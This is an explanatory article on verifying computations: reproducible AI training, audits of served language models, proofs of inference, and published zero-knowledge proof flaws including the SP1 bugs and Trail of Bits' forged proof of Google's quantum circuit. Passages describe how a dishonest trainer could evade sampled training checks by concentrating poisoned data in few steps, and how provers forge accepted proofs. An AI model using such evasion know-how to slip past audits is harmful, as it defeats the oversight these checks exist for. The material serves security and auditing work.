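Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, let the order of operations vary but correct its effects. The trainer computes with extra digits and rounds after each layer of the model, which removes most of the differences. Values near a rounding boundary can still differ. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, the first rounds to 2 and the second to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

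With these logs, three types of GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier and a small language model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for the language model took about 20 megabytes per step, which would come to 20 terabytes for a million steps. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged roundings per step, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which ones.

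If *n* values lie close enough to a boundary for the auditor to copy the trainer's logged choice, a dishonest trainer can choose among up to 2^*n* slightly different models. These models all still come from the agreed data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues think it unlikely that a trainer could use this choice to plant a particular behaviour, though they leave the question open.

### Checking a training run in 2026

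By 2026, it had become practical to repeat some training runs exactly. According to *DASH* (2026), companies increasingly make training deterministic as standard practice, although this can reduce speed by up to 37.9%. *CertiSum* (2026) extends exact repetition to low-precision training on different platforms and with different ways of dividing the work among chips.

The most open example is the language model in *OPEN-1B* (2026), which was published with its training data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary processor, an Apple computer or a consumer NVIDIA card and get the same bits. To check a particular step, a sceptic has to repeat at most 100 steps. Outsiders could also check the whole run by dividing the intervals between checkpoints among themselves, which would find even a single false step. However, the model's main calculations ran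 several times slower than they would have with standard software, and *OPEN-1B* used a newer version of RepOps, which is proprietary.

Most companies won't publish their data and weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that checks a training run as it happens and publishes only a certificate. At each step, a program on the trainer's computer records hashes of the data and a short summary of the weights before and after. It then repeats the step with a probability of 1%. The random choice depends on what the program has just recorded, so the trainer can't know beforehand which steps it will check. The program repeats the step on the same machine, so differences between types of GPU don't matter.

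For a model with 2 billion weights, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. In tests on smaller models, the system almost always detected undeclared training data in amounts that, according to earlier research, could corrupt a model.

Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which favours detection. If the data affects 500 steps, the chance that the checking program repeats at least one of them is over 99%. If a trainer concentrated the same data in ten steps, the chance would be less than 10%. The system also relies on the trainer being unable to forge or alter the checking program, which runs in disguised form on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. A cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly could replace this assumption, but would be slower.

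Governments might one day need similar checks to enforce a treaty on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests repeating random parts of the work that a country declares. It also warns that a country could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. Only the few joins would be false, so a random sample would probably miss them. To catch them, the paper proposes running a test that takes little computation on every segment. Somebody also has to repeat the sampled work without leaking it. This requires a data centre that all parties trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "a tall order".

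These methods all check that a training record is correct, but they don't establish who produced it. Anyone could download OPEN-1B's checkpoints and present them as their own work, and every training step would pass the checks. The date of the first public commitment is better evidence of who trained a model than the steps are.

### Checking a model that a company runs

A company that sells access to an AI model can save money by answering some requests with a smaller or less precise model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the tested services for Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. Some deviations may have been honest engineering choices that the companies didn't mention.

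The obvious check is to run the same model on the same prompt and compare the answers. For a long time this was unreliable, even if the model always picked the most probable next token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the problem mainly to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which it adds numbers, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company wrote software that avoids this and got identical results in 1,000 runs, but the software reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%.

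*LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have since adopted this approach. LLM-42 itself reduces the overhead by enforcing exact results only for requests that need them, such as audits. *Vosti* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof that grouping, scheduling and cached prefixes don't change the model's output on a fixed set-up. This helps an auditor who repeats a request, but it also means that nobody can tell from the output whether the server processed the whole prompt or loaded part of it from its cache.

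*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that answers can still diverge when the type or number of GPUs changes. Its method gives exact agreement across three GPU types for only part of the model's computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, even repeated runs of one model on the same input matched token for token in only 16 of 20 cases. *DiFR* (2025) concludes that checking is simple when the model, software and hardware are all fixed, but that real services vary all three. An auditor of such a service has to go back to accepting small differences, which a dishonest company can try to exploit.

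An ordinary customer usually can't repeat the computation. Doing so requires the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed, and a customer of a closed model never has all three (*FlashProve-Next*, 2026). An auditor with the weights can check on the customer's behalf. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the company commits to every intermediate value in the model's computation. The verifier then follows one random path from the output back to the input and checks each value along it. This takes little computation, but it can miss a small change outside that path.

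For open models, customers can also use statistics. If a company replaces the model in 10% of its answers, any single answer will probably be genuine, so customers have to check many. *API-TAIL* (2026) compares a service's answers with those the tester gets by running the claimed model on their own computer. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 tests, it detected a 10% replacement at least 69% of the time. This method provides good evidence about a service as a whole but little about any particular answer.

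As of late 2026, a company can make its own training or serving exactly repeatable if it accepts the overhead, and outsiders can check the work if the company gives them the weights and data. Customers of closed models still mostly have to trust the company, unless it supplies a cryptographic proof of the computation.

### Research with data that others cannot see

Scientific journals face the same problem when a study uses tax files or medical records that the researchers are not allowed to share. Some journals employ a *data editor*, who checks before publication that the study's code produces the paper's results.

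The American Economic Association, which publishes several leading economics journals, has one of the stricter policies. Authors must supply the code that turns the raw data into the data set they analysed, as well as the code for the final analysis, even if the raw data is confidential. If it is, they must also explain how another researcher could apply for access, and the data must not be available only to the authors. The data editor can then ask somebody who already has access to run the code. In France, an agency called cascad does this inside the secure centre that holds confidential government data.

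Suppose a research team can share only its cleaned data set. If a journal editor runs the final analysis on it and gets the published tables, she has confirmed only the last stage. The cleaned file is a saved intermediate result, and it would produce the same tables if somebody had invented half the patients. The code for the earlier stages doesn't rule this out, because she doesn't have the raw data to run it on. But a later researcher with access to the raw data could use the code to repeat those stages exactly.

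An inspector with access may still be unable to repeat the early stages, for example because nurses copied the values by hand from paper files. She can instead draw 300 patients at random and compare their rows with the original files. If somebody falsified 1% of the rows, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the study's conclusion depends on three altered rows out of 10,000, she will probably miss them all, so she should also check every patient whose removal would change the conclusion.

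## Proving a computation cryptographically

A research team can use a cryptographic proof to convince a journal that the team's published tables follow from confidential patient files, without showing the files to anyone, even an inspector. The team runs its program and sends the journal the results with the *proof*, a file that the journal can check much faster than it could repeat the analysis.

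Cryptographers define what such a proof establishes using a *relation* *R*(*x*, *w*), a fixed list of conditions that a computer can test. Both sides know the public values *x*, and the prover supplies private values *w*, called the *witness*. The proof establishes that the prover knows a *w* for which *R*(*x*, *w*) holds.

Suppose the shop owner's contractor wants to prove customer 42's total. The public values are the customer number, the total of 310 euros and the hash of the order file. The witness is the order file. The relation holds if the file has that hash and customer 42's orders in it add up to 310 euros.

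A proof system is *sound* if a dishonest prover can get a false statement accepted only with negligible probability. It is *succinct* if its proofs are short and quick to check, and *zero-knowledge* if they reveal nothing about the witness except that it satisfies the relation. Some succinct systems aren't zero-knowledge, which is fine if the prover doesn't need to keep the witness secret.

The prover must know a witness for which the relation holds. There are far more possible files than hashes, so some other file almost certainly has the same hash and gives customer 42 a total of 9,000 euros. Proving only that such a file exists would be worthless. Cryptographers therefore require that some procedure could recover the witness from any prover who succeeds often enough. Since nobody can find a second file with the same hash, a prover who knows a suitable file must know the real one.

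The proof doesn't show when the prover found the witness, who did the work or how much work it took. The seller with the factors of 8,051 could prove that he knows them without revealing them, but that wouldn't show that he owns a fast factoring program. To learn that work took place after a certain moment, a checker also needs something like a delay function with a fresh input.

The contractor could also load every intermediate result from last year's run, and the total would still be right if those results satisfied the relation.

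### One missing equation

Loaded values are harmless only if the relation determines what they must be. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 101, which replaces every number with its remainder after division by 101. Proof systems use the same kind of arithmetic with much larger primes.

Dividing by 7 means multiplying by the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 7. That number is 29, because 7 × 29 = 203, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. So 5/7 is 5 × 29 = 145, which leaves 44. As a check, 7 × 44 = 308, which leaves 5.

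Proof systems often express a computation as a *circuit*, a fixed set of additions and multiplications. Finding 29 takes several steps, but checking it takes one multiplication. A designer therefore lets the prover supply *w* and includes two equations, with *y* as the output:

$$7w = 1, \qquad y = 5w.$$

Only *w* = 29 satisfies the first equation, so the output must be 44. This holds whether the prover calculated 29 or read it from a table.

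Now suppose the designer forgets 7*w* = 1. The prover can supply *w* = 2, the output is 10, and the proof still verifies. He can get any other output the same way:

| *w* | 7*w* | Output 5*w* | With the check 7*w* = 1 | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 44 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 40 | 78 | 99 | Rejected | Accepted |

The cryptography hasn't failed. The proof correctly shows that the output is five times some number, which is true of every possible output.

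A check can also accept more than one value, leaving the prover a choice. If he supplies a square root of 25 and the circuit only tests *w*² = 25 modulo 101, he can use 5 or 96, because 96² = 9,216 also leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 101. The designer needs another condition, such as *w* being at most 50. Similarly, a circuit can check a quotient *a*/*b* = *y* by testing *by* = *a*, but if *a* and *b* are both zero, every *y* passes.

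The same mistake occurred in circomlib, a library for the circuit language Circom. In Circom, `=` calculates a value, while `<==` also adds the equation that the value must satisfy. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes a 2019 bug in which a programmer wrote `=` instead of `<==`. An attacker could have used it to drain Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments. According to Rekt News' *Default Settings*, Tornado Cash's developers exploited the bug themselves before anyone else could. Ordinary tests are likely to miss such a bug because unmodified software calculates the right value with either operator.

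### Random challenges

The owner's sample of 300 batches would almost certainly have missed a single false batch among a million. Proof systems can detect a single false equation because they spread its effect over many more values before sampling.

Take three equations, and for each one calculate the left side minus the right side. This error is zero if the equation holds. Suppose the errors are 0, 0 and 3. The polynomial

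$$e(X)=\frac{3(X-1)(X-2)}{2}$$

takes these values at *X* = 1, 2 and 3. Modulo 101, it is zero only at 1 and 2, so the other 99 points all reveal that something is wrong. A checker who tests one of the three equations at random finds the false one a third of the time. If she tests the polynomial at a random point, she detects it 98% of the time.

With *N* equations, the polynomial has fewer than *N* zeros. For a million equations and about 2¹²⁴ possible points, the chance of missing a false equation is below 1 in 10³¹. The prover has to commit to his values before he learns the point, because otherwise he could choose wrong values that make the polynomial zero there.

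Most systems use the *Fiat–Shamir transform* so that the prover doesn't have to wait for a checker to choose each point. The prover hashes the public values and everything sent so far, and uses the hash as the random challenge. Anyone can recompute the hash later, so they can check the finished proof without interacting with the prover. But the hash must cover every value that the challenge is supposed to test.

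A prover who knows the verifier's challenge before reporting committed values can report false ones that pass the check. Suppose the committed values are 10 and 20, and the arithmetic is modulo 101. To check both at once, the verifier multiplies the second by a challenge *r* and adds the first. If *r* = 7, the correct result is 10 + 7 × 20 = 150, which is 49 modulo 101. A prover who knows *r* in advance can report 11 and 92 instead, because 11 + 7 × 92 = 655 is also 49 modulo 101. If he had to report the values before learning *r*, these false ones would pass for only one of the 101 possible challenges.

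OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) found this type of mistake in six proof systems. To demonstrate it, the security firm invited readers to submit an accepted proof of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, even though no counterexample exists. Each repair took one or two lines of code. OtterSec partly attributes the mistakes to academic papers, which usually describe a live exchange between prover and verifier and leave programmers to decide what to hash. In systems with several modules, each programmer may also assume that another module handles the hashing.

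In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that hashing everything isn't always enough to prevent false proofs. They attacked GKR, a standard protocol, with the Fiat–Shamir transform correctly applied. For any hash function, they could construct a circuit and an accepted proof of a false statement about the circuit's output. The circuit computes the hash itself, so it can work out the challenge in advance and prepare values that pass at that point.

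They also showed that for any circuit and any desired output, they could write another circuit that computes the same function but for which the verifier accepts a proof of that output. A reviewer who checks only which function the circuit computes would miss this.

Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, because the circuits are highly contrived. This is reassuring for a shop owner who writes the program herself, but she has more reason to worry if the contractor writes it, because he could contrive such a circuit.

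### Virtual machines

Designers who write separate equations for every program have many chances to forget one. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, instead has one set of equations for the instructions of a simple processor. A programmer writes ordinary code, and a compiler translates it into those instructions. The proof shows that the program produces the claimed output from the public input and some private values. Some zkVMs are succinct but not zero-knowledge, despite the name.

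Long runs don't fit into one proof. RISC Zero's *Proof System Overview* explains that the company's machine divides a run into segments and can prove each separately. The verifier must also confirm that each segment starts in the state where the previous one ended. Otherwise the contractor could replace the table of totals between batches 499 and 500, and the proofs of both batches would still be valid.

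An audit by the security firm Veridise (2026) found a related gap in Airbender, a virtual machine from ZKsync. Airbender's verifier didn't enforce continuity between successive proofs in the random challenges used to check the machine's state. The audit also found a missing function call that left some arithmetic equations unenforced.

*NanoZK* (2026) divides a language model similarly, with a separate proof for each layer and a hash of the values passed between layers. The proofs don't compute these hashes, so something else has to link the hashed values to the values used in the proofs. The version with a formal security proof uses commitments at the boundaries between layers.

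### Proofs that include earlier proofs

A million segment proofs are a lot to store and check. In 2008 Valiant, in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation*, described how a prover can carry a single proof forward. Let *s*ᵢ be the table after batch *i*, *b*ᵢ the orders in that batch and *F* the program that processes it. The proof πᵢ shows that the contractor knows an earlier table, a batch and an earlier proof for which

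$$s_i = F(s_{i-1}, b_i) \quad\text{and}\quad V(s_{i-1}, \pi_{i-1}) = \text{accept},$$

where *V* is the verification program. In other words, he updated the table correctly, and the table he started from came with a valid proof of its own. For the first batch, the relation requires the agreed empty table instead of an earlier proof. After a million batches, the owner checks only the last proof.

She can now accept a saved table from somebody she doesn't trust, because the proof shows that a million correct steps produce it from the empty table. A cache key shows only which code and inputs someone saved the table under.

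The relation still has to tie the batches to the real orders. One way is to include a running hash, *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *b*ᵢ), in the state. The owner computes the same hash from her own copy of the orders and compares the final values. Without this check, the contractor could process invented orders correctly and still produce a valid proof.

πᵢ must show that the prover *knows* the earlier proof, because showing only that one exists would establish very little. In a succinct system, accepted proofs of false statements usually exist, but nobody can feasibly find one.

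Valiant's prover takes roughly as long as the original computation, up to a constant factor, and doesn't need to store the whole history. Afshar and Goyal, in *Verifiable Streaming Computation and Step-by-Step Zero-Knowledge*, extend the idea to inputs that arrive over time, such as a shop's orders. Their proofs can also hide the inputs.

### What an auditor has to confirm

Before relying on a valid proof, an auditor has to confirm five things:

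1. The program is the agreed one.
2. A commitment fixes the source inputs, and she knows where that commitment came from.
3. The machine's memory contained only what it should at the start.
4. The equations determine every value that the prover supplies.
5. The prover isn't reusing an old proof.

RISC Zero identifies a program by a hash of the machine's initial memory, including the loaded program. Its proofs, called receipts, don't include this memory, so the checker has to supply the hash she expects. According to RISC Zero's *Receipts 101*, she can build the hash herself or get it through a trusted channel. If she takes it from the prover, he can prove the output of any program he likes.

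Software can omit this comparison too. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), an audit of Google's proof software, found that the software didn't check a circuit's identifier when loading the circuit, and rated the flaw high-severity.

The auditor also has to read the program, because the shop's second programmer could compile his program of five stored totals for a virtual machine and still get a valid proof.

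The program can hash the source data it reads and include the hash in its public output. Eco's guide to RISC Zero's tools describes a library called Steel that does this for account balances on the Ethereum blockchain. The program checks each balance against the hash of a particular block, but somebody still has to confirm that the block belongs to the real chain. A contractor could also invent an order file, hash it and produce a valid proof of the totals. To catch this, the owner should compute the hash from her own records before she hands them over.

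A valid proof stays valid, so the contractor can replay yesterday's proof today unless the public values include something new, such as the date or a random number from the owner. The proof must also depend on that value. Singh (2026) found a bug that let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input (*Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*).

A fresh number shows only that the proof is new. If the number doesn't affect the calculation, the contractor can save all of yesterday's intermediate values and make a new proof from them without adding up the orders again.

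Checking that the equations determine every supplied value is usually the hardest part, because a virtual machine has thousands of equations. Automated tools help. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes one that runs the same program on several virtual machines and a reference simulator, then reports important differences in their behavior.

### The SP1 flaws

SP1 is a virtual machine made by the company Succinct. GitLab's *GHSA-c873-wfhp-wx5m* (2025), a security advisory from January of that year, lists missing checks in versions before 4.0.0. Guibas, in *SP1 Security Update*, explains three flaws on Succinct's behalf:

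| What the verifier failed to check | What a prover could do |
|---|---|
| Whether the prover's list matched values to the right parts of the machine | Have it check values against the wrong part |
| Whether a run marked as complete had ended | Present a partial run as a complete one |
| Whether the hash behind a challenge covered the claimed values | Choose false values after learning the challenge |

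The last flaw came from Plonky3, a library that SP1 used, and had the same structure as the example with 11 and 92. Soukhanov, one of the three researchers who attacked GKR, found it with Onur Kilic.

LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* shows how a prover could exploit the missing completion check. SP1 finalized a program's public output only at the end of the run. The researchers changed their own copy of the proving software to stop just as the program's main function began, then wrote in whatever output they wanted. They discarded the second of the run's two segments and marked the first as a complete run.

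When an SP1 program finishes, the address of its next instruction is zero. The verifier should have checked that this address was zero for any run marked as complete, but one layer of the system didn't. As a result, an unmodified verifier accepted a proof that a program for testing primes had found 42 to be prime. The researchers also produced an accepted proof that they knew the secret key to the first Bitcoin address.

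They didn't change either program, so an auditor comparing program hashes would have found nothing wrong. Guibas notes that the final proofs checked on blockchains did include the completion check, although a similar attack affected one feature of the blockchain verifier. Blockworks' *Succinct's SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that Succinct fixed the flaws before any funds were at risk.

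LambdaClass considers it a second bug that a program's output isn't fixed if the program stops early. Succinct replies that the program's author is responsible for not stopping it early. An author's care wouldn't have helped against the exploit, because the prover stopped the program without the author's involvement. Succinct's answer is more reasonable once the verifier checks for completion, because an auditor can then look for an early stop in the program's code.

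Two auditing firms had reviewed the code that failed to check the prover's list, and Succinct found the flaw later, while preparing a new version. Formal proofs can go further than an audit, but they also have limits. For SP1 Hypercube, a later version, Succinct and the company Nethermind proved by computer that the equations for 62 instructions are sound. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that these proofs assume that the memory is consistent and that the machine's parts are connected correctly.

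They also assume that one jump instruction always produces an address divisible by 4. The official specification first sets the address's lowest bit to zero, but SP1 left this step out, so some legitimate runs failed. A standard set of processor tests revealed the problem.

### An unfinished setup

Veil Cash and FoomCash, two cryptocurrency services, had a much simpler flaw. Both used Groth16, a proof system that needs a *trusted setup*, in which several people generate public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroy the secrets. Anyone who knew all of the secrets could forge proofs, but one honest participant is enough to prevent this.

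The parameters include four numbers, α, β, γ and δ, in an encoded form that lets anyone check products without learning the numbers. A proof consists of three encoded numbers, *A*, *B* and *C*. Leaving out the encoding, the verifier tests

$$AB = \alpha\beta + X\gamma + C\delta,$$

where *X* depends on the public values. If γ and δ are independent secrets, a prover can't choose *C* to cancel *X*.

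The setup software, snarkjs, gives γ and δ the same value as a placeholder. A later step changes δ, but neither service ran it. With γ = δ, a forger can copy α and β from the public parameters as *A* and *B*, and set *C* = −*X*. The last two terms cancel, leaving αβ = αβ. The verifier accepts this proof for any public values, and the forger needs no witness.

Around 20 February 2026, an attacker used this against Veil Cash. Users could withdraw 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) by proving that they had made a deposit. The attacker submitted 29 forged proofs in one transaction and took 2.9 ETH, everything in the pool. According to Rekt News, the attacker later returned all the money.

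The same forgery worked against FoomCash, a lottery, a few days later. Rekt News puts the loss at $2.26 million, and zkSecurity puts it at about $1.4 million. zkSecurity says well-meaning hackers emptied the contracts to keep criminals from doing so, but Rekt News doubts the project's own account of this rescue.

An auditor could have caught the mistake by comparing two entries in the public parameters. Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil Cash, but its assignment didn't include the verifier. Testing the service with honest proofs wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because they pass with the placeholder too. zkSecurity says the same could have happened to its own clients and that it will now insist on reviewing how they deploy their systems.

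### What proofs of AI inference show

Making a proof takes far more computing than running the program. If it takes fifty times as much, the contractor's twelve-day run needs 600 days of proving on the same machine, and the owner would do better to repeat the run herself. A proof makes more sense if the data is secret or if many people want to check the same result.

Customers of a company that sells access to a closed AI model can't repeat its *inference* (running the trained model to answer a request) because they don't have the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured zkLLM, an earlier proof system, on a model with 7 billion weights. One proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. The paper's own method commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, but it checks only one random path through them.

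In November 2026, Anthropic and several outside cryptographers published FlashProve, which hides the model's weights. A company using the system commits to a model and then proves that its replies come from that model, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

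Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which describes a competing system, points out what FlashProve leaves unproved. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. This setting doesn't check random sampling, and the proof still passes for a reply that the company has cut short. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

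Sable proves the whole reply, including the decision to stop and any random choices. The random seed depends on a number from the customer, so the company can't pick a seed that suits it. For Qwen2.5-32B and 4,096 tokens, a proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as much computing as producing the tokens. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

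Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models and auditors better than companies that want to keep their weights secret.

Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the usual arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test stay within 1.7 percentage points of the originals' scores. The company has to serve the whole-number version to its customers, because the proof doesn't cover replies produced by the original.

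*FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher, avoids this by checking the ordinary model with a tolerance for rounding. The company can keep its usual software, including prefix caching. The system accepts intermediate values loaded from a cache if they agree with the committed weights within the tolerance. But to save computation, it proves only a random sample of the work.

By default, the system is designed to catch a company that skips or falsifies at least half of the computation. The probability that 105 random samples all miss the false work is then at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the company's chance of success would stay below 1 in a trillion. The system draws three such sets, 315 samples in total, to cover different parts of the work. The guarantee doesn't cover a company that skips slightly less than half. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total to 2,073 samples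 and requires about 6.6 times as much proving.

*FlashProve-Next* also includes a fresh number from the customer in each request, so the company can't reuse an old reply and its proof. The scheme guarantees that the company holds intermediate values consistent with the reply, but not that a particular machine computed them. *FlashProve-Next* argues that making up such values afterwards would take at least as much computation as answering honestly.

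All these proofs refer to a commitment to the weights, so the customer has to know which model the commitment represents. For an open model, anyone can download the weights and recompute Sable's commitment. A customer of a closed model gets the commitment from the company. The proofs can show her that Monday's and Friday's replies came from the same weights, but not that these are the weights the company advertised. If an outside evaluator publishes the commitment with its test results, she can check whether her replies came from the model it tested.

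## The forged proof of a quantum circuit's cost

A cryptographic proof can be valid and still support a false claim if the program it covers doesn't check enough. In April 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this on a proof Google had published less than three weeks earlier.

Google's proof concerned the digital signatures that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum. An owner's private key is a large number *k*. The public key is the point you get by adding a fixed point on the elliptic curve secp256k1 to itself *k* times. No ordinary computer can feasibly work backwards from the public key to *k*, but a large quantum computer could, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994.

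Most of that algorithm's work consists of adding points. The sum of two different points (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂) is normally

$$\lambda=\frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1},\qquad x_3=\lambda^2-x_1-x_2,\qquad y_3=\lambda(x_1-x_3)-y_1,$$

with all arithmetic modulo a 256-bit prime. The division is the most expensive step.

Researchers measure a quantum circuit's cost mainly by how many logical qubits (error-corrected units of memory) and Toffoli gates it uses. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates are hard to run on real hardware, so their number largely determines how long an attack takes.

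Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, announced two circuits for point addition. One needs at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the other at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. A full attack uses 28 additions, each with about 197,000 extra gates for looking up stored points, so the second circuit leads to

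$$28\times(2{,}100{,}000+196{,}608)\approx 64\text{ million gates.}$$

Google estimates that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could find a private key about nine minutes after the public key appears. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it goes through.

Google's team had published its earlier circuits for breaking RSA, another widely used cryptosystem, but it kept this one secret. Babbush and colleagues argue that attackers could use the details, while defenders only need to know how close the threat is. They also worried that publishing an estimate without evidence could itself damage confidence in a currency. A zero-knowledge proof was meant to provide that evidence without revealing the design.

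### How Google tested a secret circuit

Google wrote an ordinary program and ran it in SP1, Succinct's zero-knowledge virtual machine. The secret circuit was the witness. The program did four things:

1. It hashed the circuit and published the hash.
2. It derived 9,024 test inputs from the circuit.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input and compared each result with the correct sum.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and stopped with an error if the circuit exceeded the stated limits.

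An ordinary computer can't simulate most quantum circuits of this size, so Google allowed only operations that such a computer can simulate. Those operations are enough for point addition.

The program chose the inputs by hashing the circuit's own bytes (the Fiat–Shamir transform), so Google had to settle on a circuit before it could learn the inputs. The same hash determined the results of simulated quantum measurements, so Google couldn't pick favourable ones.

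Like the contractor with his sampled batches, a prover can still change an irrelevant detail and try again. This is why Google used so many tests. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes all 9,024 with probability

$$0.99^{9024}\approx 2^{-130},$$

and no feasible number of attempts would be enough. Google could accept 99% accuracy because Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the sums are wrong.

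Retrying can hide lower error rates. In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) took two circuits from a later public competition that chose its tests the same way, adapted them for use in a full attack, and ran them on 100,000 fresh inputs. One failed on 215 and the other on 39. A circuit with the lower failure rate would pass 9,024 random tests about 3% of the time, so its designer could expect to find a passing set after about 34 tries.

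Both rates are well within Google's 1% allowance. However, Long and colleagues warn that a failure rate measured on random points may not apply to a full attack, whose points aren't random. After the first step, for example, the running total can take only 65,536 values. They also note that a circuit can produce every sum correctly and still introduce sign errors that ruin the quantum computation, so the competition tested for those errors separately.

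### A proof with no Toffoli gates

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presents a proof that Google's original verification software accepted. Its stated limits are lower than Google's on every measure:

| Stated upper limit | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
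| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

The circuit behind this proof gave the correct sum on all 9,024 tests. But it used 5,980,691 Toffoli gates, more than twice either of Google's limits, and no quantum computer could run it.

Keegan Ryan, who built the forgery, exploited two missing checks. The first was a check on the codes that tell the program which kind of operation to perform. The program didn't reject codes other than the 18 valid ones. It normally counted each Toffoli gate before performing it, but certain invalid codes made it perform the gate without counting it. Google's programmers had probably omitted the check because every extra instruction increases the computation needed to produce a proof.

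The second missing check let Ryan break the basic rule that quantum gates must be reversible, meaning that the qubits' earlier values can be recovered from their later ones. A Toffoli gate is reversible because applying it twice restores the original values, but only if the qubit it flips is different from the two it reads. The program didn't check this, so Ryan could reset a qubit to 0 and erase its earlier value.

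This saved him a lot of work. A quantum circuit must return its temporary qubits to 0, because leftover values would disturb the rest of the computation, and it can't simply erase them. Returning them to 0 takes extra gates and often extra qubits to record the earlier steps. In older designs based on a similar method of division, the record alone takes about 512 qubits.

Even with this advantage, Ryan's first complete circuit needed 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's smaller circuit. He had no more flaws to exploit, so he improved the division. His method uses four numbers, two of which get shorter as the other two get longer, and he saved space by storing them in shared memory. The figures for qubits and total operations were therefore accurate counts of what the simulator ran, but they didn't describe a quantum circuit.

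As Bischoff points out in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, a count of 0 Toffoli gates reveals the forgery. But Ryan could have chosen any limit, and if he had stated 1.9 million gates, nobody could have told from the proof that it wasn't a real advance.

Trail of Bits announced the forgery and published the code, so it deceived nobody. If someone had presented the same proof as a scientific discovery, it would have been a correct but dishonest output, because the sums were right but the account of how the circuit computed them was false.

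### What failed and what held

The exploit that LambdaClass demonstrated in an earlier version of SP1 let a prover change a program's output, but in this case SP1 worked correctly. The forged proof established that Google's program had received some private input, finished without an error and published the stated limits. It did not establish that a suitable quantum circuit existed, because the program failed to reject some inputs that weren't suitable circuits.

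To expose the forgery, someone had to read the program and consider what inputs a hostile prover might give it. Comparing program hashes would not have exposed it, because Trail of Bits had run Google's program unchanged. More random tests would not have helped either, because the circuit's sums were correct.

The same kind of fault can occur in code that many programs share. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes one in a library for OpenVM, another virtual machine. The library did not check a value supplied by the prover, so a dishonest prover could get certain false equations accepted even though OpenVM's proof system was sound.

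Google corrected its program and, in the 17 April version of its paper, thanked Ryan for finding the fault. Trail of Bits says the flaws don't affect Google's scientific claims. Somebody could have used them to forge such a proof, but that isn't evidence that Google did. Until Google fixed the program, though, a sceptic had little evidence beyond the company's word that its circuits were genuine.

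A verifier uses a verification key to identify which program a proof covers. Correcting the program changes its key, but the revised paper prints the same key as the forged proof. Anyone checking Google's claim should therefore compile the corrected program and compute the key from it.

### Open circuits after two months

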